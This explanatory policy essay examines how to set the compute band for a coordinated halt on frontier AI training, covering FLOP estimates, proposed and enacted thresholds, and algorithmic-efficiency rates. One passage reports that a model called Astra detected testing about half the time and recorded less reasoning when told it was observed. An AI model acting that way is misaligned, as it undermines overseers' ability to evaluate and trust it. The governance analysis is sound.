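# Setting the compute band for a scale-wide halt on AI training as algorithms become more efficient

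## What is a scale-wide training halt, and why does it need a compute band?

A scale-wide training halt is a proposed rule for companies that build the most advanced AI models. When one model shows a dangerous capability, every developer with a training run of comparable scale has to stop that run, even if its own models have shown no such capability. Scale here means the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

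Whoever writes such a rule has to say how many FLOP count as comparable. The range they choose is the compute band, and its lower edge is the figure below which training may continue. Developers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation, so a lower edge that covers the dangerous runs this year may be too high to cover them next year.

A scale-wide halt also stops companies whose own models have shown no problem, partly because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Every week of such a pause gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to go first, even if all of them would like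 a slowdown. The rivals are also close behind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one of them has just trained a model that can do something dangerous, another company with a similar amount of compute is probably close to doing the same, so stopping only the first gains little time.

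### From the test to the restart

Suppose a developer finishes training a model with 5×10^26 FLOP. Evaluators test it for dangerous capabilities that the rule listed beforehand, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network by itself. The model scores above the threshold on one of them. That result is the capability trigger, and the model is now the trigger model. Its developer stops further work on it. A regulator, or whoever runs the scheme, notifies the other developers, and each of them stops any training run inside the compute band. During the halt, researchers study the capability and work on safeguards, and the regulator states what a developer must show before training can resume.

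Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out an early, five-step version of this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development. Other developers are told of the failure and pause "related" research and development too. The capability is then analyzed and safety precautions are put in place. Developers resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett propose four ways to make developers comply: public pressure alone, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor who tests everyone's models, or a legal duty.

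The other developers must therefore pause "related" work, but the five steps give no size of run to define that word. Reading it as "of comparable scale" has the advantage that someone can check it. It could also mean work on the same capability, but nobody trains a large language model "on" bioweapons. The model picks up that knowledge along with everything else, so a developer in the middle of a general-purpose run could sincerely say that the run has nothing to do with pathogens. Or it could mean work that uses the same methods, which outsiders mostly cannot see because companies keep their methods secret. Members of a voluntary scheme can perhaps settle such questions among themselves, but a legal duty needs a clearer definition, because a company with a few billion dollars of idle chips would soon contest a vague one in court.

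The restart is at least as hard to specify. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses it for international treaties that cap training compute, and most of his points carry over. He wants a condition for loosening the cap to be accurate, so that it reflects whether the risk has really fallen, and verifiable, so that the parties can agree on when it has been met. These requirements conflict, because progress in safety research is hard to establish unambiguously. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare by accumulating unused compute and methods, usually called overhang. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation, founded at the start of that period, specifies the conditions for safe development.

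### The alternative: a standing cap

The treaty Finke has in mind would set a standing cap on the compute anyone may use for training, whether or not any model has failed a test. He notes that even a cap below what companies commonly use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

A standing limit can also apply to how a company divides its computing, rather than to single runs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share that goes to research on making models more capable, whether or not a dangerous model has appeared. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway in which AI systems speed up AI research) by a year.

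A triggered halt has one clear advantage over these. Whoever writes a standing cap has to defend a number before anyone can point to a model of that size and say what is wrong with it, whereas the number in a triggered halt starts from what a particular model, trained with a known amount of compute, was measured doing. Nobody has to stop anything before then, which makes the rule cheaper for developers and probably easier to pass.

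The drawback of this trigger is that it acts late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares a similar policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Under that policy, a company halts if outside auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. This stops one company at a time, but the objection applies equally to a trigger that stops all of them. By the time the evaluators have their result, the dangerous model exists, its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) are on a server that someone might break into, and other companies may be weeks from the same point. Regulators can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by setting the trigger at an early warning sign instead of the feared capability itself, or by placing the band's lower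 edge well below the trigger model's compute.

### Why capability cannot pick out the runs

A halt meant to prevent a dangerous capability can't target only the training runs that would produce it, because nobody knows in advance which runs those are. Evaluators can test a model partway through training, but they can miss abilities that appear only with more training. Testing the finished model is more reliable, but by then the developer has already built what the halt was supposed to prevent.

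Safety tests may be unreliable even on a finished model. Rodriguez reports that the people who tested Astra found it could tell it was in a test around half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. A regulator might still accept such tests as a trigger, since one alarming result is enough to set off a halt and missing one leaves things as they were. It would be much harder to rely on them to sort through dozens of half-trained models at rival companies and clear some to continue.

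By contrast, anyone with access to the plans for a large training run can estimate its compute, in FLOP, before it begins, because the developer has already chosen the model's size, collected the data and reserved the chips. The start of the halt therefore depends on capability, while compute determines which developers must stop. Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because two runs of equal size can produce quite different models if one developer has better methods or data.

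The band normally has no upper limit. With the same methods, more compute generally produces a more capable model, so if a run of 5×10^26 FLOP produced something dangerous, a run ten times larger is more worrying. An upper limit would also let a developer escape the halt by adding chips until its run was too big for the band. Usually, then, only the lower limit has to be decided.

### Counting the FLOP

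Developers train a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict a huge body of text and other data piece by piece, which produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model useful through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the model afterwards to answer a question or work through a task. It also takes computation, sometimes a lot, but does not change the model's weights.

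For pretraining there is a standard estimate:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per parameter for each token. They do roughly one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameters. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only part of its network for any given token, the formula uses the number of parameters in use per token, not the much larger total.

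Now take the trigger model from above, and say that it has one trillion parameters, all of them in use for every token, and that its developer pretrained it on 67 trillion tokens:

6 × (1×10^12) × (6.7×10^13) = 4.02×10^26

Pretraining therefore took about 4×10^26 FLOP, and post-training added another 1×10^26, for the total of 5×10^26. The post-training figure is harder to calculate from the formula because in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learns from only some of them. An inspector would need the developer's logs to calculate it.

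The total can also be calculated from the hardware. If the developer used 100,000 chips that each sustained 4×10^14 FLOP per second, together they did 4×10^19 FLOP per second, so pretraining took 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, and post-training took another 29 days. An inspector who knows the number of chips and the dates can check the developer's claim without seeing the model. I don't expect the two calculations to agree exactly, but a company that wanted to hide a run of this size would have to falsify the figures behind both.

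Even in this example, the lower edge of the band is open to dispute. Suppose a rival has just finished pretraining a model the same size as the trigger model, using 4×10^26 FLOP, and has not begun post-training. If the regulator sets the lower edge at the trigger model's total compute, including post-training, the rival's run so far falls below the band, even though both base models took the same amount of compute.

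### A halt at one company

Nobody has yet carried out a scale-wide halt, but individual developers have voluntarily stopped runs. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly so that the company can improve the security of its model weights and its alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend), according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei writes that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will wait longer if it is unhappy with its progress by January.

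UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), citing the notes to the essay, reports that smaller-scale internal research continued during the delay and that Amodei expects it to make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. So even a company halting only itself, with full knowledge of its own plans, needed a scale threshold to separate the delayed run from the research that continued. Anthropic could leave that threshold to its managers' judgement, but a regulator who has to apply the same threshold to five competing companies would need to specify it in FLOP.

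Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a forecasting model to estimate how much the six weeks without pretraining delayed dangerous capabilities. The median is only 2 to 3 days, because research and development did not stop. He thinks this is a slight underestimate, and any such forecast is very uncertain. But if it is anywhere near right, the pause delayed dangerous capabilities by far less than six weeks, and what a halt permits below the compute line matters nearly as much as what it forbids above it.

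Outsiders may also be unable to verify such a delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. It also notes that the company had already told investors, in its stock-market filing of 26 October, that it was delaying a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes that the schedule did change in some way. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and chips on post-training anyway. I know of no evidence for this, but a developer would look for this loophole in a halt that covered only pretraining.

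### What Amodei would put into law

The essay is mostly about legislation, and part of it comes close to a halt. Lifland quotes its proposal that government should be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases if they pose an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined administrative process. To slow the frontier more generally, Amodei considers a law that would either limit the compute companies use to make models more capable or block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching safety and security. UA.News reports that he prefers the thresholds and would have an agency set them.

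This power would stop a particular model that falls short. It would not automatically stop a second company because of what the first company's model did. An agency could achieve much the same effect by blocking comparable runs one after another, but it would face the earlier problem that a model that has not finished training has not "reached" any threshold yet. The agency would have to guess whether the model will reach it from something observable in advance, and compute is the main candidate.

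Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time if his belief about safety is wrong, and wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. Lifland disagrees with Amodei and would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

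The point about benefits is much weaker against a triggered halt, since people could keep using existing models and no run would stop until a test had found something. The point about authoritarian states still applies in full, because a halt that binds only American companies leaves Chinese ones free to train at any scale they can manage. A long halt would outlast the US companies' lead, which Amodei puts at about 6 to 12 months at most.

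No law or treaty appears to include a compute band for a triggered, scale-wide halt. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to determine which developers have duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Neither requires a company to stop training because another company's model failed a test.

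## Where could the line be drawn in raw training compute?

A band in raw training compute counts every FLOP the same, whatever methods the developer used, and stops runs whose total is above the lower edge. That edge can be a number fixed in the rule, a fraction of the trigger model's compute, or a fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run. All three may give much the same figure on the day of a halt, but the figures differ greatly when the model that fails its test is not the one people expected.

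### Setting the edge

Suppose the rule reaches down tenfold from the trigger model, which used 5×10^26 FLOP. The edge is then 5×10^25 FLOP, so a rival with a run of 8×10^25 has to stop it, while one with a run of 2×10^25 can carry on. (Tenfold is only a round number for illustration, since the right margin is a question of its own.)

A legislature could instead write 10^26 FLOP into the statute. The trigger model used five times that much compute, but the run of 8×10^25 would continue. With a fixed number, every developer would know years in advance which of its runs a halt could stop, and there would be little to argue about in court. But legislators would have to pick the number before any model had failed a test. If a company with better methods then got the same dangerous capability from 7×10^25 FLOP, a halt above 10^26 would leave every competitor free to train a model of that size.

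An edge at a tenth of the trigger model's compute would fall to 7×10^24 in that case, and those competitors would have to stop. The regulator needs only one company's figures to calculate it, and inspectors will be examining that company anyway. They shouldn't take the company's word, though. Its own run has already stopped, so it has a motive to understate the compute it used, which would lower the edge and force more of its rivals to stop. Checking the claim against the number of chips and the dates of the run would help. Developers also can't plan around this edge as they can around a fixed number, because they know the formula but not which model will trigger the halt.

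The edge could instead be set at a tenth of the largest run. If the trigger model is also the largest, the edge is 5×10^25 FLOP, as before. If the trigger is the efficient model with 7×10^25 FLOP and the record is still 5×10^26, the edge stays at 5×10^25, and rivals building a similar model are only just inside the band. Once somebody trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the edge rises to 10^26 and those rivals are outside it. A big, harmless model at an unrelated company can therefore loosen the halt. The regulator would also have to know the size of every company's largest run, which companies often keep secret. For these reasons, the largest run is a poor basis for deciding who stops after a failed test, though it may be a good one for deciding which developers deserve attention in normal times.

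### Limits people have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compiles the compute limits from eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals focus on verification and don't specify a limit. Of the four that do, all from 2025, the strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). The others are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre).

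| Proposal | Prohibits training above (FLOP) | Regulates training above (FLOP) | Limits on processing speed (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22, by monitoring | Monitoring above about 1.6×10^16 (16 H100 chips) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25, by licence | Prohibition above 10^19, licence above 10^17 |
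| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25, by licence | Prohibition above 10^20, licence above 10^18 |

The prohibitions start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range, even though everyone proposing them wants to stop dangerous development. The trigger model would be 500 times over the lowest limit, but its developer could have trained it legally under the highest limit with a licence.

Limits on processing speed cap how fast a developer can compute, regardless of the total. Scher and colleagues would leave up to about 16 H100s (Nvidia chips for AI work) unmonitored, because a very large run on so few chips would take too long to be practical. A speed limit can also rule out a run that a limit on total compute would allow. The 100,000 chips in the running example sustain 4×10^19 FLOP per second, which exceeds Miotti's speed limit, although the run's total of 5×10^26 FLOP is under his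 training limit. At 10^19 FLOP per second, the same run would take about 19 months instead of five, giving inspectors much longer to notice something wrong.

All four numbers are standing caps, not proposals for the lower edge of a triggered band. A clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a triggered halt. It lets the agreement's technical body order a pause of "a training run or class of training runs" if monitoring shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. But the draft already prohibits most runs above 10^24, so this power would mainly affect fairly small ones. Its list of definitions also omits "class", so anyone applying that term would have the same problem as with "related" and "comparable".

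### MIRI's case for 10^24

Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains MIRI's numbers.

MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Adopting its limit of 10^24 FLOP would mean gambling that this is not enough to train one with the methods that exist when the agreement begins. MIRI thinks that setting the limit too low would sacrifice a great deal of value but that setting it too high would be much worse. It therefore chooses a limit below the compute used to train models that people already use and that it considers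 not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24.

There are two more reasons for a lower threshold. The best current models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, since AI companies have begun to say they can't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. Also, MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect a year or two later, when better methods will get more out of 10^24 FLOP than current methods do.

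The monitoring line is set at 10^22 because sixteen H100s would take about a week to do that much computing, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. The same chips would need 730 days to reach 10^24. Inspectors would approve each run between the two lines before it started and check that it used only methods on an approved list. They would also learn what models trained at that scale can do, which would help them notice if the prohibition had become too loose.

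That approved list matters a lot to anyone who wants to reuse the compute limits. Scher and colleagues combine these limits with a ban on research into better training algorithms and a separate, lower limit for post-training existing models. If the ban works, a 10^24 FLOP training run produces roughly the same capability in the fifth year as in the first. A scale-wide halt that stopped large training runs but allowed research to continue would lack this protection.

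A regulator setting the line after a halt is triggered has information that MIRI lacks. The trigger model's failed test shows that 5×10^26 FLOP is enough for the dangerous capability with that developer's methods. Nobody knows how much less would also be enough, so a regulator as cautious as MIRI might still set the line at 10^24 FLOP. That 500-fold band would stop runs that cost about $1 million because of one that, at the same price per FLOP, cost about $500 million.

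A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is far below the levels at which current EU and Californian rules begin, so politicians may dismiss it as extreme. The commenter also suspected that regulators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than from any safety analysis, and thought their recent backtracking might even help the case for a stricter halt. MIRI's side replied that the post had focused on the safety analysis. That is a fair reply, but the limit can only protect people if governments adopt it.

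The other objection is harder to answer. The commenter thinks 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, in which case a single H100 could do the training in a little over a day. No inspectors could prevent that, so the commenter would design a plan that didn't depend on enforcing such a limit. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

Much larger clusters are also hard to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can mostly detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much worse below that. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second as in the running example, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month but would need four years to reach 5×10^25. The higher edge is therefore far easier to enforce against secret training. This matters less if the halt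 binds only a handful of well-known companies whose data centres the regulator can already enter.

### Thresholds already in law

Existing laws set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

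California's SB 53 sets its line at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer above the line must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

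New York's RAISE Act will use the same 10^26 threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed coverage of models that developers made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability for far less compute, so a rule that counts only the smaller model's own training may not cover it.

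The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the House, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

The illustrative edge of 5×10^25 lies between the European and American figures. A developer with a run of 8×10^25 already has duties under the EU's act if it offers the model in the EU, but California's law doesn't apply to that run. An American regulator who ordered a halt at 5×10^25 might be contacting some developers for the first time.

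All these lines trigger duties rather than halts, and the EU and California provide for revising theirs. Legislators can draw a rough line when a mistake only leads to an unnecessary report. If they use the same number for a halt, a mistake leaves a data centre idle for months or lets a dangerous run continue.

The Californian text counts the compute a developer intends to use as well as what it has already used, and this would be worth copying. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has started training a model for which it "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the line. Without similar wording, a run planned for 3×10^26 FLOP that had so far used 2×10^25 would be outside a band starting at 5×10^25. Its developer could keep training for weeks after the halt began and stop only on reaching 5×10^25.

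### How many models a line would catch

A fixed line covers more models every year because developers keep spending more on training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval), with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the interval is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. In April 2025, when the paper was written, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 2 exceeded 10^26.

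The projection starts with the total computing the world would use for AI. Training compute for released models had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast of chip supply and use gave 3.4-fold growth. Giving the lower figure three times the weight yields growth of about 4.1-fold a year. The projection then assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

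Kumar and Manning then divided this training compute among models of different sizes. In data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023, collected by the research group Epoch AI, the models in each tenfold size range together used roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below. About 90% of training compute therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would continue and that the largest run would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, drawing models at random until they had used up the compute available at each size.

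The forecast is much steadier for lines tied to the largest run. The median number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is 14 to 16 in every year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90% intervals range from 6 to 35. A regulator could plan staffing more easily around this count than around a total that reaches 165 and keeps rising.

However, the steadiness follows partly from the assumption that compute always divides among sizes in the same way relative to the largest run, which keeps the number of models near the top from changing much. The historical counts offer some independent support. There were 7, 19, 16 and 11 models in the years 2020 to 2023, which vary a lot but show no obvious trend. Kumar and Manning also checked that their intervals contained every historical count for those years, but they had fitted the method to data from the same period, so the check is weaker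 evidence about 2028 than it seems. They expect their medians to be too low because Epoch's data include only notable models.

A halt would interrupt far fewer runs than these totals suggest, because most of the models counted are already finished. If developers train 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, and each takes 145 days, like the trigger model, about six of those runs would be in progress on an average day. The true number would be higher, because the forecast omits models that companies never release, but a regulator could still contact all the developers in an afternoon.

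### What GPT-5 does to the case for raw FLOP

MIRI uses FLOP partly because it can be estimated in advance and checked by outsiders, as described earlier, and partly because it tracks cost, which protects small developers. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. At that rate, a run at the illustrative edge of 5×10^25 would cost about $50 million, so a small developer is unlikely to reach it by accident.

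These points suggest that compute is easy to measure, but a halt also needs compute to track capability at least roughly. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a difficult case for that requirement. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. The exact amounts are uncertain, but Epoch thinks it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

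Post-training explains this. Until around September 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between benchmarks.

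In that illustration the total falls from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine. At the same ratio, matching a trigger model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP would take about 5.4×10^25 FLOP, which is barely inside the tenfold band. One change in method could therefore use up almost the whole margin. Another reduction that large may be unlikely for the trigger model, since a fifth of its compute already goes to post-training and it has presumably had some of the benefit. But few people outside the companies would have known in advance that the first such change was coming.

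How much this harms a raw-FLOP band depends on which model fails the test. If a model like GPT-5 is the trigger, a lower edge at a tenth of its compute also covers bigger, less efficient runs like GPT-4.5, so the halt works as intended. If a model like GPT-4.5 is the trigger, the edge is based on an inefficient training recipe, and a competitor with a better one might reach the same capability while staying below the edge. An edge tied to the largest run has this problem in both cases, because it is still based on GPT-4.5 even after a smaller model has overtaken it.

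Epoch AI didn't expect training compute to keep falling. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model because it was short of time, under pressure from competitors, and lacked the data and spare compute for experiments to do the same at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5 was a temporary exception, and more compute still generally goes with more capability. Such exceptions are less of a problem for a standing threshold, which only has to be roughly right over several years. They matter more during a halt, which may last only a few months and gives every developer below the compute limit a strong reason to look for other ways to gain capability without more training compute.

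The comparison also depends on what counts as training. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included. A large model may also have generated training data for a smaller one, and Epoch asks whether the large model's training should then count towards the small one's total. New York's discarded distillation clause would have covered some such models without requiring a FLOP count. A raw-FLOP band needs an explicit rule on this, because otherwise a developer who had finished a large model before the halt could use it to teach a small one and report only the small one's FLOP.

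## How fast does better software erode a compute line?

GPT-5 overtook a larger predecessor mostly because of one big change in method. Most improvements are smaller, but together they cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, with the main estimates running from about 3x to 60x. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better training data. The faster it is, the sooner the band's lower edge stops being useful.

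### From two training runs to a yearly rate

Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much compute an older and a newer method need to get the same result. The result may be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a pretraining loss, which is the average error a base model makes when it predicts text it hasn't seen. Suppose the older method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some score, and a newer one that appears 18 months later needs 2.5×10^24. The newer method is four times as efficient, which works out to a factor of 4^(1/1.5), or about 2.5, per year. This yearly factor is the efficiency rate, g.

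If g stays constant, a capability that costs C today will cost this much after t years:

C / g^t

The trigger model took 5×10^26 FLOP. At 10x a year, a developer could get the same capability from 5×10^25 FLOP one year later and from 5×10^24 after two years. If the lower edge is M times below the trigger model's compute, the margin lasts for

t = log M / log g

years. A tenfold margin therefore lasts about 2.1 years at 3x a year, one year at 10x and 6.7 months at 60x. After that, a run just below the edge can produce the very capability that set off the halt, and any developer may start one.

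The formula also assumes that nobody had better methods than the trigger model's developer when the halt began. If a rival's methods were already twice as efficient, the tenfold margin is fivefold for that rival, and it lasts a little over eight months if efficiency improves 10x a year.

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that once a margin is gone, a government has to lower the threshold for the data centres it monitors. Dangerous training also starts to fit on small clusters that nobody monitors as the compute it needs keeps falling.

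### What the estimates are based on

The standard figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2023. They fitted formulas for pretraining loss in which one part of the loss shrinks as a model gets more parameters and another shrinks as it trains on more data. In most versions, both parts also shrink exponentially with the calendar date, which stands in for better methods. They then calculated that better methods alone take about eight months to lower the loss by as much as doubling compute would, which is close to 3x a year.

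Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so efficiency gains in parameters and tokens multiply. If a year of progress made each parameter worth 1.5 times as much and each token worth twice as much, a run would match one that used three times the compute a year earlier.

This is a good figure for the history of pretraining, but it covers only the period before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys estimates for pretraining and finds that their error bars span about 1.1x to 300x a year. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and models outgrow benchmarks too quickly for anyone to follow one test for long. Some researchers pick a capability level and fit a line to the few models that reached it with progressively less compute. With so few points, one unusual model can distort the slope, and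 the method has occasionally given rates as implausible as 30,000x a year.

Others, including Ho and colleagues, fit a statistical model to compute, capability and date, so their estimates depend on the model's assumptions. The survey's author admits that one of their own papers assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption may have inflated the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

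One estimate avoids most of the statistics by comparing two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, which implies that software efficiency improves 2x to 5x a year. The survey gives a best guess of 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but cautions that the guess might be different on another day.

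MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. For each score level, the paper fits a line through the models that set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The median slope across levels is 16x a year, while an average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60x. The figure in the title therefore depends partly on those weights. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, at perhaps 20x.

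| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | How long a tenfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3x | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training compute | 10x (80% interval 2x–50x) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
| MIRI, median slope | All training compute, 2023–2025 | 16x | 10 months |
| MIRI, forecast | All training compute, the year ahead | 20x (80% interval 2x–200x) | 9 months (5 months to 3.3 years) |
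| MIRI, weighted average | All training compute, 2023–2025 | 60x | 6.7 months |

### Why 3x and 60x can both be right

The low figure leaves out post-training, and the high ones cover only the years in which post-training improved most. Epoch AI attributes a tenfold saving to reasoning training. If that saving falls within a two-year window, it multiplies the yearly rate by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. Removing it would lower MIRI's 16x to roughly 5x and its 60x to roughly 19x. The tenfold figure is uncertain, so this arithmetic is rough, but removing the saving closes a good part of the gap. Whether to leave it out depends on whether another saving of that size is coming, and we can't tell that from past data.

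Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. Some of the fall in training compute may therefore be computation that has moved to inference, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

Benchmarks may exaggerate the rate too. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought 16x to 26x a year was reasonable for how fast the cost of reaching a benchmark score falls, but too high for catch-up progress in general, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's author shares the worry but gives it limited weight, because models that improve on benchmarks also improve somewhat at other things.

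### A halt needs the catch-up rate

Catch-up progress reduces the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress lets the developers with the most compute build a model more capable than any before it. The two can move at different speeds because a company that is catching up already knows the goal is reachable, and it can copy published methods, hire people who have done it before, or train on a stronger model's outputs.

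The lower edge of the band depends on the catch-up rate. When a halt begins, the trigger model has already shown the dangerous capability, so the regulator needs to know how soon someone could reproduce it with a smaller training run. The rate of frontier progress is more relevant to how large a jump to expect when the halt ends.

The rate should also count every kind of gain, including distillation, because a developer below the edge may use them all. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with only 3% of the original's training compute. If the same ratio held for the trigger model, a copy would take 1.5×10^25 FLOP, less than a third of the illustrative edge. There is no good reason to expect exactly that ratio for a much larger model with broader abilities, and rivals may not have access to the trigger model's outputs.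 But the example shows why 3x, a rate for pretraining alone, is too optimistic for this purpose.

None of these estimates directly measures how fast the compute needed for a dangerous capability is falling. The compute needed to reach a high score on a general index might fall faster or slower than the compute needed to train a model that can break into a defended network. It therefore seems sensible to plan for efficiency gains of about 10x a year and check that the halt would still work at 60x.

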